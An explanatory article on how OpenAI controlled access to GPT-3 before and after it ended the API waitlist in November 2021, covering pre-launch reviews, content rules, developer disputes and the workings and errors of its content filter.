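# OpenAI's API Usage Guidelines When the Waitlist Ended (November 2021)

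## How OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 before November 2021

GPT-3 is a language model that the American company OpenAI introduced in 2020. It continues the text it is given, and people can use it for many tasks, such as answering questions, drafting emails and summarizing, by typing an instruction or a few examples. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API) rather than publishing the model. A developer's software sent text to OpenAI's servers, where the model ran, and received new text back.

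For most of the API's first year and a half, OpenAI screened developers on a waitlist before they could try GPT-3 and reviewed their products before launch. It ended the waitlist for developers in supported countries on 18 November 2021, three days after revising its rules on what they could build. It kept requiring approval before launch until autumn 2022.

### Why OpenAI kept the model on its own servers

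OpenAI had released GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, in stages. It later told the NTIA, a US government agency, that it had published the full weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, after seeing no significant misuse. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, and the developer cannot take them back.

In its launch post of 11 June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API this time. Sales would pay for research, few organizations besides big companies could run such large models, and OpenAI could respond to misuse. The company wrote that because it is hard to predict what people will build, it "feels inherently safer" to use an API and widen access over time than to release an open-source model whose access nobody can adjust afterwards. OpenAI later rewrote parts of the post, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quoted this passage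 at the time, so it was in the original.

If OpenAI had wanted only the ability to revoke access, it could have admitted everyone and then cut off the abusers. It also wanted advance screening, saying it could not anticipate all the consequences of the technology, so it opened the API as a private beta.

### The waitlist

Applicants filled in a short form. Flowrite (2020), a start-up that built an email-writing tool on GPT-3, reproduced the main question, which was how the applicant might use the API and what benefits or risks they saw in that use. Flowrite's founders wrote about 200 words. They also emailed Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and took a picture of themselves with a flipchart they had decorated to get the company's attention. They got access five days after applying, whereas a commenter in *What are you building with GPT-3?*, a thread on the Indie Hackers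 forum, had been trying to get access for over a year.

Two anecdotes are too few to show the usual wait, but they suggest that enthusiasm and a direct email could matter alongside risk. Flowrite could only guess at the criteria, and its guesses were revenue, social benefit and help in improving the API. OpenAI had already received tens of thousands of applications for the API by September 2020, when it announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020). The waitlist was also an imprecise way to judge risk, because applicants described their plans before using the model and seeing what it did.

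### The pre-launch review

A blog's copy of the launch post from 31 July 2020, *OpenAI API* (2020), has OpenAI vetting users individually and promising to cut off harmful uses. It has nothing on reviewing products. By 18 September OpenAI had rewritten its answer on misuse to include a "mandatory production review process" for every application before it could go live. It may have begun the reviews earlier than it announced them. Reviewers asked five things:

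- Does OpenAI currently support this use?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the developer plan to address misuse?
- Who are the end users?

OpenAI paid particular attention to how open-ended an application was, meaning how easily people could use it to generate large amounts of text from whatever prompts they liked. A developer could make a product safer by narrowing its topics, limiting the length of inputs and outputs, filtering the text, restricting who could use it, or having a person check the results.

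In its September text, OpenAI also widened the grounds for losing access. In July it had threatened to cut off uses that caused physical or mental harm. It now added uses intended to cause harm and applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users". A developer could therefore lose access because users might misuse its product, even if no one had shown that they did.

The review applied even to very small products. Steve Tingiris wrote in his developer guide *Exploring GPT-3* (August 2021) that OpenAI judged each application individually, and that developers could be sure of the answer only by going through the process. OpenAI considered an application live, and therefore in need of approval, once it served the model's output to more than five people, including the developer's own colleagues. If a developer launched without approval, OpenAI could revoke their access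 key immediately and without warning, and could permanently block their account.

More than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). The company reviewed all applications, required safety measures such as rate limits or human checks before launch, and probed products for weaknesses. According to Tingiris, the review was also meant to help OpenAI and developers plan for enough computing capacity. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer posting as jkane asked whether reviewers cared how original or compelling an idea was. An OpenAI employee replied that the review's primary purpose was safety, and that the company tried to give feedback to those it turned down so that they could amend their products.

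### What developers had to submit

Developers applied through the Pre-Launch Review Request form. The surviving copy is undated, and OpenAI has marked it deprecated in favour of a simpler "App Review" form, a name it adopted in March 2022. The surviving copy is consistent with what Tingiris described in 2021 (contact details, a LinkedIn profile, a video, the use case, plans for growth), so it is a fair guide to the process before November 2021, though OpenAI may have changed individual questions.

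Applicants confirmed that they had read the rules, then described their product in no more than five lines and picked its main use. OpenAI helped them estimate their volume by giving prices in tokens, the short chunks of text it used to measure usage. A hundred dollars bought just under 1.7 million tokens from davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, or about ten times as many from the smaller curie.

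Developers also had to submit a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing the product handling several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. This was the most informative item on the form because it showed how the product actually responded to such inputs, rather than how the developer planned to deal with misuse. However, developers chose which inputs to show.

Applicants also stated the longest input a user could enter and the longest output the model could return, and had to exclude any text that their software added to the user's words. Garg, a developer who described the process in *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, saw the input cap as partly a protection for developers, who paid for every token and could face a large bill if someone abused the product. Garg also had to make users log in, and thought that charging them improved the odds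 of approval. The form's last substantial question covered other ways of reducing risk, such as monitoring, filtering content, handling personal data and telling users that a machine had written the text.

OpenAI usually replied within two business days, with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

### Three tiers of use

OpenAI based these decisions on a document called the use case guidelines. The guidelines divided applications into those OpenAI would almost always approve, those it judged case by case against set conditions, and those it did not allow.

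In the middle tier, OpenAI sometimes approved tools that summarize text if they took at most 150 tokens of input, about a paragraph, and used OpenAI's content filter to exclude text it labelled unsafe, according to a passage that a developer quoted in *Confused with the use case guideline*. The developer asked whether the cap applied to a user's whole text or to each request sent to the model, and concluded that OpenAI might approve a product that split 600 tokens into four requests. If that was right, the cap did little to limit how much text a user could summarize. OpenAI disallowed applications that misled people into thinking a human had written the responses. In a reply to Harish in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, OpenAI said that developers did not have to disclose that they used GPT-3, but users had to know that the text did not come from a person.

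OpenAI changed the guidelines at least three times in 2021 before the November revision, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). On 26 February it "clarified the impermissibility" of tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts, which implies that OpenAI thought it had already ruled them out. On 12 March it added detailed requirements for the case-by-case tier, and on 4 August it added information about generating computer code. Each entry is a single line, so the changelog shows the general direction of each change but few details.

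### An easy case: answering from a file

Tingiris's book takes an application called GPT Answers through this process. The application lets users ask anything but answers only from a file the developer has supplied, so it does well on the reviewers' question about open-endedness. Tingiris concluded that it fell in the "almost-always approvable" tier, but warned that this did not guarantee approval. He still worked through OpenAI's safety recommendations and planned changes to the application before submitting the form, partly to improve its chances.

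It matters here that the developer supplies the file. A participant in jkane's thread pointed out that if users could upload their own documents and ask questions about them, they could get around the limit on summarizers by uploading a long text and asking for a summary. The same basic design could be narrow or fairly open depending on who controlled the source material. That is a good reason to review products one at a time, but it is also why developers found the outcome hard to predict.

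### The hard case: chatbots

In a forum thread titled *Safety guidance*, a developer described Raven, a chatbot meant to discuss anything, and an OpenAI employee answered that open-ended chatbots were "a disallowed use case". The developers then quoted OpenAI's documentation, which was less absolute. Under it, OpenAI occasionally approved social chatbots that were not meant as companions, if the developer could reliably hold them to a fixed list of topics. OpenAI banned flirtatious, romantic and sexual bots outright, while general friendship bots with open-ended topics faced a "very high bar". In the next reply, the employee also referred to a high bar.

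The difference may have been small in practice, because a bot that can talk about anything is hard to restrict to a list of topics. But it mattered to someone deciding whether to spend months on a product, and OpenAI staff had described it in two different ways in the same thread.

The developer who opened *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* was halfway through building a product when the rules changed and OpenAI no longer allowed it. The developer wrote that the changes seemed arbitrary and asked what exactly was dangerous about certain topics of conversation. OpenAI replied with a list of risks: false information in a medical emergency, prejudice, encouragement of self-harm or gambling, incitement to violence, and physical damage where the model controlled equipment. OpenAI meant to reduce these risks by allowing only chatbots with a clear business purpose or value to the user.

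The developer was not persuaded, arguing that a character in a game will not mislead anyone about a medical emergency and that nothing on the list explained the ban on romance, which looked like a way of avoiding bad publicity. The point about context is fair, but it applies to some of the risks more than others, since a player in distress is a real person whatever the setting. The developer was right that the list did not explain the ban on romance. A reason that would explain it appears in another thread, *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?*, where the answer is no, because people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it or turn to it for medical or legal advice. Attachment is a more serious worry than publicity, but OpenAI's reply to the developer did not mention it.

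None of these threads is dated. The first two use the name "use case guidelines", which OpenAI dropped on 15 November 2021, so they probably predate the revision. The thread that mentions attachment may be later, and OpenAI may have hardened its position by then.

### Samantha

The best-known dispute over these rules concerned Samantha, a chatbot that the game designer Jason Rohrer built on GPT-3 in 2020 and released on a public website called Project December. Visitors could talk to Samantha or make their own bot with "any imaginable personality", as Rohrer put it in an interview with CodeNewbie. This made Project December about as open-ended, in OpenAI's terms, as an application can be.

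In July 2021, the San Francisco Chronicle published a long essay about a man who had used the site to imitate his dead fiancée. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) misdates the essay to July 2020, but a MetaFilter post about it, *The Jessica Simulation* (2021), is dated 23 July 2021. Traffic jumped, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. According to Futurism, within days of the essay OpenAI raised concerns that people could train their bots to be racist or overtly sexual. It told Rohrer to dilute the project or close it, and its terms included an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, and on 1 September he announced on Twitter that Samantha's "death sentence" had arrived by email.

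Rohrer told The Register, the technology site whose interview Futurism drew on, that the idea of dangerous chatbots "seems laughable". Rohrer argued that users were consenting adults and that monitoring them would have been an intrusion, because talking to a machine was "the most private conversation you can have". Rohrer conceded that some users had probably made their bots sexually explicit. OpenAI did not answer The Register's request for comment, so this account of the dispute comes mostly from Rohrer. The Next Web (2021) sided with OpenAI in an opinion piece and complained that hype about GPT-3's abilities had reached a dangerous level.

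OpenAI had a strong case under its written rules. It had said since September 2020 that weak guardrails were reason enough to end access, and Rohrer had turned down a guardrail. But the review was supposed to come before launch, and Rohrer's site ran for about a year before OpenAI imposed its terms, even though he had started it on a borrowed beta-testing login and a public website was well past the five-person limit. After the cutoff, Samantha ran on weaker models for a while, until Rohrer shut it down.

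## What the November 2021 texts changed and what they kept

In a changelog entry dated 15 November, OpenAI said it had renamed the use case guidelines "Usage guidelines", added a section called "Content guidelines", and changed the bullet points on almost always approved and disallowed uses. Three days later, in the blog post *OpenAI's API now available with no waitlist*, OpenAI (2021) announced that developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting right away.

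Of the two gates a developer had faced, only the waitlist fell.

| | Before November 2021 | From 18 November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Trying the API | Developers joined a waitlist and OpenAI screened them | Developers in supported countries signed up and started at once |
| Launching a product | OpenAI had to approve it first | OpenAI still had to approve it first |
| Permitted kinds of application | Three tiers: almost always approved, case by case, disallowed | OpenAI changed the lists of almost always approved and disallowed uses; details unknown |
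| Permitted content | General bans on harmful use, and rules for particular products such as chatbots | Nine named categories of prohibited text |

The changelog's one-line summary is the only known record of how OpenAI changed the two lists of uses. It gives no examples, so OpenAI may have allowed more kinds of application, prohibited more, or both. The company said in the blog post that it expected to allow "even more use cases over time", which weakly suggests it thought it had recently allowed some. The changelog mentions no change to the case-by-case tier, so conditions such as the 150-token limit on summarizers probably carried over.

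### Approval before launch

The blog post is easy to misread because OpenAI never said outright that developers still needed permission to launch. It wrote only, in a list of achievements, that its work "allows us to review applications before they go live". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) similarly reported that OpenAI "can review" applications. Voicebot's *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021) reported that the API was open to everyone and that individual access approval was no longer necessary. That was roughly right about experimenting, but a reader could easily have thought it covered launching too.

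IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* was more careful. Its reporter found it unclear whether OpenAI would keep reviewing developers project by project, and the company had not answered his or her question by publication. Axios interviewed Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of products and partnerships, and reported in *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) that developers would still need the company's approval for "production-scale applications". The blog post shows that OpenAI was still reviewing products, and the Axios report shows that the review was compulsory. The changelog is consistent with this, since OpenAI did not record an end to waiting for approval until October 2022.

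There is no sign that OpenAI had raised the threshold of five people at which a product had previously counted as live. "Production-scale" sounds like a higher threshold, but it may only be a journalist's shorthand.

Under the waitlist, developers had to describe a plan before they had used the model. Now they could start without answering any questions and build a working prototype for OpenAI to judge. This gave reviewers something better to assess, but OpenAI could now refuse a project after developers had spent weeks on it.

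### Who could sign up

The API was also unavailable to developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped*. James Kobielus, an analyst at the data consultancy TDWI, told AIwire that the excluded countries included several known sponsors of terrorism, but that OpenAI had not explained how it chose them. He wanted to know who decided, and whether a country could lose access if its developers abused the API with their government's support.

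Sanctions or terrorism may explain why OpenAI excluded some countries, but they don't explain why it excluded Peru. In March 2022, the forum user Abel1011 (2022) was still hoping that OpenAI would add Peru, in a post titled *Why GPT-3 api login is blocked in my country?* A year later, Wang (2023) raised the same complaint about ChatGPT in a letter to Nature, *OpenAI – explain why some countries are excluded from ChatGPT*. The 2026 version of OpenAI's help page, *OpenAI API – Supported Countries and Territories*, lists only the places OpenAI supports and warns that it may block accounts used anywhere else.

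The country list was a cruder safeguard than the waitlist. OpenAI had at least used the old form to ask applicants what they meant to do, whereas the list excluded developers in Lima and admitted those in London, however careful they were.

### The nine categories

The content guidelines prohibit users from knowingly generating nine kinds of text, or allowing others to do so:

- **Hate:** text that expresses or encourages hatred of people because of their identity.
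- **Harassment:** text intended to threaten, bully or harass an individual.
- **Violence:** text that promotes or glorifies violence, or takes pleasure in other people's suffering or humiliation.
- **Self-harm:** text that encourages or depicts self-harm, including suicide, cutting and eating disorders.
- **Adult:** text meant to arouse sexual excitement, or that promotes sexual services. Sex education and wellness are exempt.
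- **Political:** text that attempts to influence the political process, or that is for use in a campaign.
- **Spam:** unsolicited bulk text.
- **Deception:** false or misleading text, such as fraud and disinformation.
- **Malware:** ransomware, keyloggers, viruses and other software meant to do harm.

Some definitions are broader than others. A war novel can describe a massacre without promoting or glorifying violence, so the violence category doesn't cover it, but a novel in which a character commits suicide seems to be prohibited because the self-harm category covers text that merely "depicts" the act. The political category has no exception for honest persuasion, and as worded it would cover a truthful leaflet for a school board candidate or a letter asking a senator to vote for a bill. The deception category, taken literally, covers all fiction, though OpenAI's examples make clear that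 it meant fraud and disinformation.

Some of the categories also depend on purpose. Content counts as harassment only if it is intended to harass, and as adult content only if it is meant to arouse. A person who knows the context can often judge the purpose, but software that sees only the text may not be able to.

OpenAI did not say why it added these rules three days before it opened the API, but the timing makes sense. The old guidelines dealt mainly with products, and OpenAI was about to let in many people without vetting them. Many of them would only experiment and have no product to review, but rules about text would cover them from their first prompt.

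Rules of this kind give a company grounds to act. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compares them to the policies of public libraries that let visitors use a 3D printer but forbid them to print untraceable guns. An acceptable use policy lists what is forbidden and authorizes the model's developer to punish users who generate it, for instance by limiting their queries or banning their accounts, but the model can still produce the forbidden text.

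### "Knowingly" and "allowing others"

GPT-3 sometimes produced offensive or false text that nobody had asked for. The word "knowingly" exempted users who got such text by accident. Without it, anyone who asked an innocent question and got a false answer would have broken the rule on deception.

The words "allowing others" extend the rule to developers. If a customer of a writing tool deliberately uses it to produce hate speech, the customer has broken the rule, and the tool's developer may have too by allowing it. OpenAI did not say how much a developer had to know about such use, or how hard it had to try to stop it. OpenAI had already warned in September 2020 that developers with weak guardrails could lose their access.

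AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, was an earlier example of what this could mean in practice. According to its makers' account, *OpenAI and Filters*, they discovered in early 2021 that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children. They went to OpenAI, which changed its content policy to prohibit such text. OpenAI let them either build their own filter in very little time or adopt OpenAI's, which blocked all sex and fantasy violence. They built their own, and it wrongly flagged many innocent stories. To stay compliant, they also had staff read players' stories, but players saw this as an invasion of privacy, and the makers ended the practice in August 2021.

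Some of the banned players had not written the offending text. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the data the makers had used to adapt the model. The makers removed it and trained a new model, but the new model still produced unsafe text, and they concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had the same problem. This account comes from the makers, who published it after changing their main supplier. If it is accurate, the rule needed the word "knowingly", because without it users would be punished for what the company had put into the model.

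Developers could pass the rule on to their customers, as the business software company Persana AI did almost verbatim. Its undated *AI Content Policy* uses OpenAI's sentence about knowingly generating content or allowing others to do so, followed by the same definitions, and threatens to block anyone who misuses the platform. A developer with such a policy can show that it told its users the rules, although copying a list does little to prevent misuse.

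OpenAI made one exception, saying it worked with researchers who wanted to use the API for research or to build products that address the harms on the list. Such work may require breaking the rules. Someone measuring how well GPT-3 writes disinformation has to generate it, and someone building a hate speech detector may need examples of hate speech. OpenAI invited these researchers to get in touch, but the blog post included no criteria or procedure for the exception, so they had no assurance of permission.

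### What was clarification and what was new

OpenAI described the content guidelines as a clarification. It wrote that its policies had "always prohibited" uses that went against its Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, and that hate speech "remains prohibited". This is fair for several categories. OpenAI's definition of safety, which Tingiris quoted in August 2021, already covered psychological and social harm, distress and misinformation. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, an OpenAI employee quoted documentation that strictly prohibited intentionally spreading misleading information. Putting such rules in one list made them easier to find but changed little about what people could do.

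The rule on adult content, by contrast, reads like a new restriction with its own rationale. OpenAI wrote that it was "also prohibiting" types of content, "like adult content", where its system could not "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use". OpenAI already disallowed sexual chatbots and had acted against the stories on AI Dungeon, but those rules covered one kind of product and one kind of abuse, while the November rule covered any text meant to arouse, whatever the product.

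It is unclear whether the political category was new. Voicebot reported that the prohibitions "now include" politics, adult topics and violence, which suggests that all three were new, but it did not compare them with the earlier rules. OpenAI gave no separate reason for the political ban. It may have had the same reason in mind as for adult content. The word "like" leaves this possibility open, and telling manipulation from ordinary campaigning is at least as hard as telling harmful erotica from acceptable erotica.

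Kobielus thought the ban on adult content "a bit overbroad". He pointed out that censors a century earlier had banned James Joyce's *Ulysses* and D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover* for depicting activities that might fit OpenAI's description, and he did not want to give today's censors a precedent for restricting machine-generated art. OpenAI's definition partly supports him. *Ulysses* probably isn't "meant to arouse sexual excitement", but it contains a lot of what OpenAI gave as an example of such content, "the description of sexual activity".

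OpenAI could have agreed with all of this and kept the ban. It had said that some uses of erotic writing were acceptable, that its system could not pick them out, and that it intended to allow them as the system improved. The disagreement is therefore about who should bear the burden of a poor filter, which OpenAI chose to place on novelists.

OpenAI would still have needed a working filter for adult content even if it had decided which adult products to allow case by case. Its staff reviewed every product before launch, and they could have approved a tool for romance novelists while refusing one for harassing former partners. But they would not have seen each text that users generated after a product was approved. AI Dungeon is the best argument against this approach, because an adventure game is a reasonable product and the trouble came from what some players did with it.

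OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, which is later and undated, let authors publish books and stories written partly with the API only if the topics were not related to adult content, a broader category than content "meant to arouse". OpenAI's current usage policies no longer contain a blanket ban on adult content, though they still forbid political campaigning. The company later planned a chatbot for erotic conversation with adults but dropped it, according to InsideHook's *OpenAI Won't Proceed With Launch of Sexy Chatbot*.

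### Was it open?

Bill Weinberg, an open-source strategist at Linux Pundit, told AIwire that dropping the waitlist was "a huge step in the right direction" and a sign of OpenAI's confidence in its model. But he disputed that GPT-3 was open source. He said the content guidelines were laudable in intent but would not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard of freedom of use. The Initiative maintains the usual definition of open source, which does not let a licence restrict what people use the software for, so even a ban on harassment would violate it.

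Weinberg was right about the definition of open source, but it is not clear that OpenAI needed the correction. AIwire did not quote the company calling GPT-3 open source, and the blog post does not call it that. OpenAI chose an API partly so that it could restrict use.

Readers of Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Gets a Little Bit More Open* (2021) had a similar argument. One complained that nobody could download this "open" project and run it themselves. Another asked whether it would be acceptable for a pen seller to dictate what the buyer wrote with it, and what would happen if every pen maker did so. A third replied that the buyer of a pen owns it, while OpenAI's model still belonged to OpenAI. That reply doesn't address what would happen if every seller set the same terms. If every capable model came with the same list of banned uses, people would have none they could use to write a campaign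 leaflet.

### OpenAI's case for opening access

OpenAI said that its "progress with safeguards" had made it possible to drop the waitlist. It named several improvements:

- the Instruct series, versions of GPT-3 that follow instructions better
- question-answering tools that draw on documents a developer supplies, such as product guides
- a free content filter, with more targeted filters on trial with some customers
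- review of applications before launch, and monitoring for misuse

Not all of these measures address the people OpenAI had just stopped screening. Product reviews don't catch someone who never launches a product. The question-answering tools make a customer support bot more accurate but do not hinder a propagandist, and a model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better. Monitoring was the main protection against a person experimenting alone with bad intentions, and OpenAI said the least about it.

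VentureBeat's coverage of the announcement also cited outside research. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute had found that GPT-3 could write text that might draw people into far-right extremism. A Georgetown University group had used it to write stories around a false narrative, alter news articles to push a point of view, and produce tweets on chosen disinformation themes. These studies showed what a determined user could do with GPT-3, but not how often anyone was doing it. VentureBeat also cited work suggesting that language models handle minority dialects poorly, so speakers have to switch to "white-aligned English". None of the nine categories addresses that problem, because no user intends it.

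Welinder also told Axios that wider access was useful for "solving AI safety in practice". He said OpenAI could start "when the stakes are low in some sense", then improve step by step and build the tools and organization it would need later. He told AIwire that OpenAI wanted to learn how people could use its technology.

This is a good argument for releasing weak models before strong ones. It less clearly supports ending the waitlist, since OpenAI already had tens of thousands of developers to learn from, and by March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat. But OpenAI could not learn from them how unscreened users behave, because a screened group contains few people who would lie on a form or never bother to fill one in. OpenAI would have to deal with such people eventually, and they could do less harm while the model was still fairly limited. The argument's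 weak point is the phrase "in some sense", because stakes that were low for OpenAI, or for society, might not be low for the target of a harassment campaign.

Axios noted that OpenAI also stood to gain commercially. Bakz Awan, who made YouTube videos about GPT-3, credited the company for waiting. He told Voicebot that OpenAI had "intentionally stunted growth" when everyone wanted to try the model, and had given up money for safety. Rob Enderle, another analyst who spoke to AIwire, praised OpenAI for taking the dangers of AI seriously and for its "ability to scale the protections".

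Enderle had little evidence for that last point, because OpenAI gave no measurements in the announcement. It did not say how often the filter missed harmful text or blocked harmless text, how much safer the Instruct models were, or how many applications its reviewers had refused. It also did not say what level of safety had made the waitlist unnecessary, or how far short of that level it had been a year earlier. Welinder told Axios that OpenAI had found very little misuse, but gave no figure. Developers could try the new models and the filter themselves, but they had no way to check how well OpenAI's monitoring worked.

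## How the free content filter worked

Developers were using the content filter months before OpenAI dropped the waitlist. On 26 July 2021, GitHub user robgon-art (2021) posted code for it in *Get warning level of text from GPT-3*, and Tingiris's August 2021 guide for Packt has a chapter on content filtering. In November, OpenAI listed the filter among the past year's improvements. A JavaScript version last updated in April 2022, aliyeysides's *OpenAI JS content filter*, has the same prompt and cutoff as the July code, so that prompt and cutoff almost certainly applied in November 2021 too.

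### From text to label

The filter ran through the API like any other OpenAI model: a developer sent it text, and it returned a continuation. In this case the continuation was a label. The developer's software went through these steps:

1. It put the text into a fixed template, which consisted of a special marker, the text itself, a line with two hyphens, and the word "Label:".
2. It asked the filter for one token, with randomness set to zero so that the filter returned its most probable answer. This was normally 0 (safe), 1 (sensitive) or 2 (unsafe).
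3. It also asked for the log probabilities of the ten likeliest answers.
4. If the answer was 0 or 1, it accepted it. If the answer was 2, it checked how probable the 2 was.

A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. It is zero for a certainty and more negative for less probable answers. The code compared the log probability of the 2 with −0.355, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.70. If the log probability was lower than that, the code discarded the 2 as a likely false positive and used whichever of 0 and 1 was more probable.

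Suppose the filter gave a text a 60% probability of being unsafe, 15% of being sensitive and 25% of being safe. The first answer would be 2 (unsafe), but 60% is below the cutoff, so the code would compare the other two probabilities and return "safe", even though the filter had put the chance that the text was sensitive or unsafe at 75%. OpenAI could have made "sensitive" the fallback for doubtful cases, but it chose a rule that could change a label from "unsafe" directly to "safe".

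The code defaulted to the stricter result when something went wrong. It kept the 2 if neither 0 nor 1 was among the ten most likely answers, and it treated the text as unsafe if the filter returned anything other than 0, 1 or 2.

### The list of animals

The cutoff confused people. In the OpenAI forum thread *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output as unsafe*, Osho reported using GPT-3 to generate a list of animals. The list began with bee, mouse and duck and ended with a remark about Japanese words. The filter labelled the output 2, with a log probability of −0.35437.

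That is a probability of about 0.7016, just above the cutoff of about 0.7012, so the published code kept the label 2, "unsafe".

The first person to reply got this backwards, telling Osho that a 2 was a problem only if its log probability was below −0.355, so the list was "good to go". Osho answered with OpenAI's sample code, which discards a 2 only when its log probability is below the cutoff. The last person to post agreed with the code and explained that a higher log probability meant the text was more likely to be unsafe.

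The code and the last post are right. A developer who followed the first reply would have blocked the texts the filter classified with the least confidence and shown users the ones it rated most likely to be unsafe. Osho was also right that a list of animals is harmless, but the filter had misclassified it, and reading the cutoff backwards would not have fixed that. Nobody in the thread worked out which words had caused the error.

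The last post attributes the mistaken reply to Joey, who answered questions about the filter for OpenAI. In another thread, *Other languages and unsafe completions*, Joey correctly told Cosmin that a developer could show a text labelled 2 if the log probability was below −0.355. The wording caused part of the confusion. Participants in Osho's thread talked about when to "accept" a 2, and Osho had to ask whether that meant accepting the label or the text.

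### What developers had to do themselves

The filter labelled text but didn't block it. Developers had to call the filter, interpret the label and decide what to do. OpenAI recommended not showing users any text with a final label of 2, and Joey suggested generating new text instead. Developers could show text labelled 0 or 1, so in practice the filter mostly sorted text into two groups, and developers could choose whether to treat sensitive text differently.

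OpenAI's documentation had sample code only in Python, so developers who used other languages had to translate it. Several posted their attempts in a forum thread, *Content-Filter JS code*. One version returned only true or false, so it didn't distinguish safe text from sensitive text. Another works out whether 0 or 1 is more probable but then, apparently by mistake, overwrites the result and returns 1 whenever 1 has any listed probability. Neither problem would have let through text that OpenAI's own code blocked, but such differences could make two products using the same filter behave differently.

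OpenAI could require developers to use the filter when it reviewed their applications before launch, as it did with some summarizing tools, but not while they were only experimenting. OpenAI checked text in the Playground, its web page for trying out models, but the filter only produced a warning there.

### False alarms

Joey told Giada in *How does the content filter work?* that the filter was "built to err on the side of caution". *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that OpenAI's documentation described the filter as a beta version and warned of a high rate of false positives. In the survey's example, the filter flagged a wholly positive statement containing the word "lesbian" as unsafe. This error is worse than mislabelling a list of animals, because a product that hides flagged sentences ends up hiding ordinary writing about a minority.

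The filter could also flag harmless text in other languages. Cosmin, who had just got into the beta, tried a Romanian text in the Playground and got a warning that it was unsafe. He suspected the word "cum", which means "how" in Romanian. Joey replied that the API worked best in English and that Cosmin could report the mistake.

These anecdotes can't show how often the filter was wrong. Giada had asked for percentages, but Joey gave none and said OpenAI would add more specific answers to the documentation if they became available. OpenAI does not seem to have published any accuracy figures for the 2021 filter. The anecdotes are also all about harmless text that the filter flagged. There is even less evidence about harmful text that it missed, which would have been harder for a developer to notice.

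### Three labels and nine categories

The filter's labels only partly matched the nine categories of text that OpenAI prohibited in November 2021. A developer in the JavaScript thread described label 2 as covering profane, prejudiced or hateful language, material unsuitable for work, and text that portrays certain people or groups in a harmful way. This overlaps with the categories for hate and adult content, and probably harassment. It also includes swearing, which OpenAI had not prohibited, and omits spam, political campaigning, deception and malware. The filter was therefore not meant to catch a polite fraudulent email or a campaign leaflet, though either could break the rules.

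A developer also could not tell from a single label which rule a text might have broken. If the filter labeled a novelist's chapter 2, the reason might have been a sex scene, a slur or a swear word.

In November, OpenAI was already testing targeted filters, each meant for a specific category, though it did not name the categories. By March 2022 it had in-house classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). These may have developed from the filters on trial, though OpenAI did not say so. OpenAI used the classifiers to remove unwanted text from its training data, and acknowledged that classifying individual outputs reliably was "difficult".

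### The Moderation endpoint

On 10 August 2022 OpenAI introduced a replacement for the filter, the Moderation endpoint, in *New and improved content moderation tooling*, a blog post by Todor Markov, Chong Zhang and colleagues. Developers sent the endpoint a text and received a score for each category of harm, along with a decision on whether to flag the text. They no longer had to build a prompt or handle log probabilities.

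The endpoint was free for text generated with OpenAI's API. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use* (2022) reported that OpenAI would charge for checking other text, and that the messaging app NGL was using the endpoint to detect bullying among its young users. The blog post now says that OpenAI does not support third-party traffic, so the company probably changed its terms and edited the post. The endpoint only scored text and covered only some of the categories that OpenAI's policy prohibited, although SiliconANGLE reported that it would block all of them.

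*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), a technical paper by the same team, describes a model with five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The model also scored three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence. OpenAI held back the harassment category at launch because it needed more work.

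The main difficulty was that harmful text is rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts the team sampled included self-harm, so people labelling random prompts would have to read thousands to find one example. The team instead had an early version of the model score a large batch of real traffic. People then labelled a mixture of random texts, texts with high scores, and texts with uncertain scores. About 40% of the texts chosen this way contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of texts chosen at random.

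Training on real traffic made a large difference. The team measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the model flags. A model trained only on public data scored 0.06 for self-harm on OpenAI's traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised this to 0.09, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic raised it to 0.62. This supports Welinder's argument for learning from real use, though not necessarily from unscreened users.

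The team compared the finished model with Perspective, a widely used tool from Google's Jigsaw unit for detecting toxic comments:

| Test | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public test set: sexual content | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI's public test set: hate | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI's public test set: violence | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI's public test set: harassment | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Hate on Twitter (TweetEval) | 0.60 | 0.65 |
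| Hate on the white supremacist forum Stormfront | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Jigsaw's test set: toxic comments | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Jigsaw's test set: threats | 0.75 | 0.61 |

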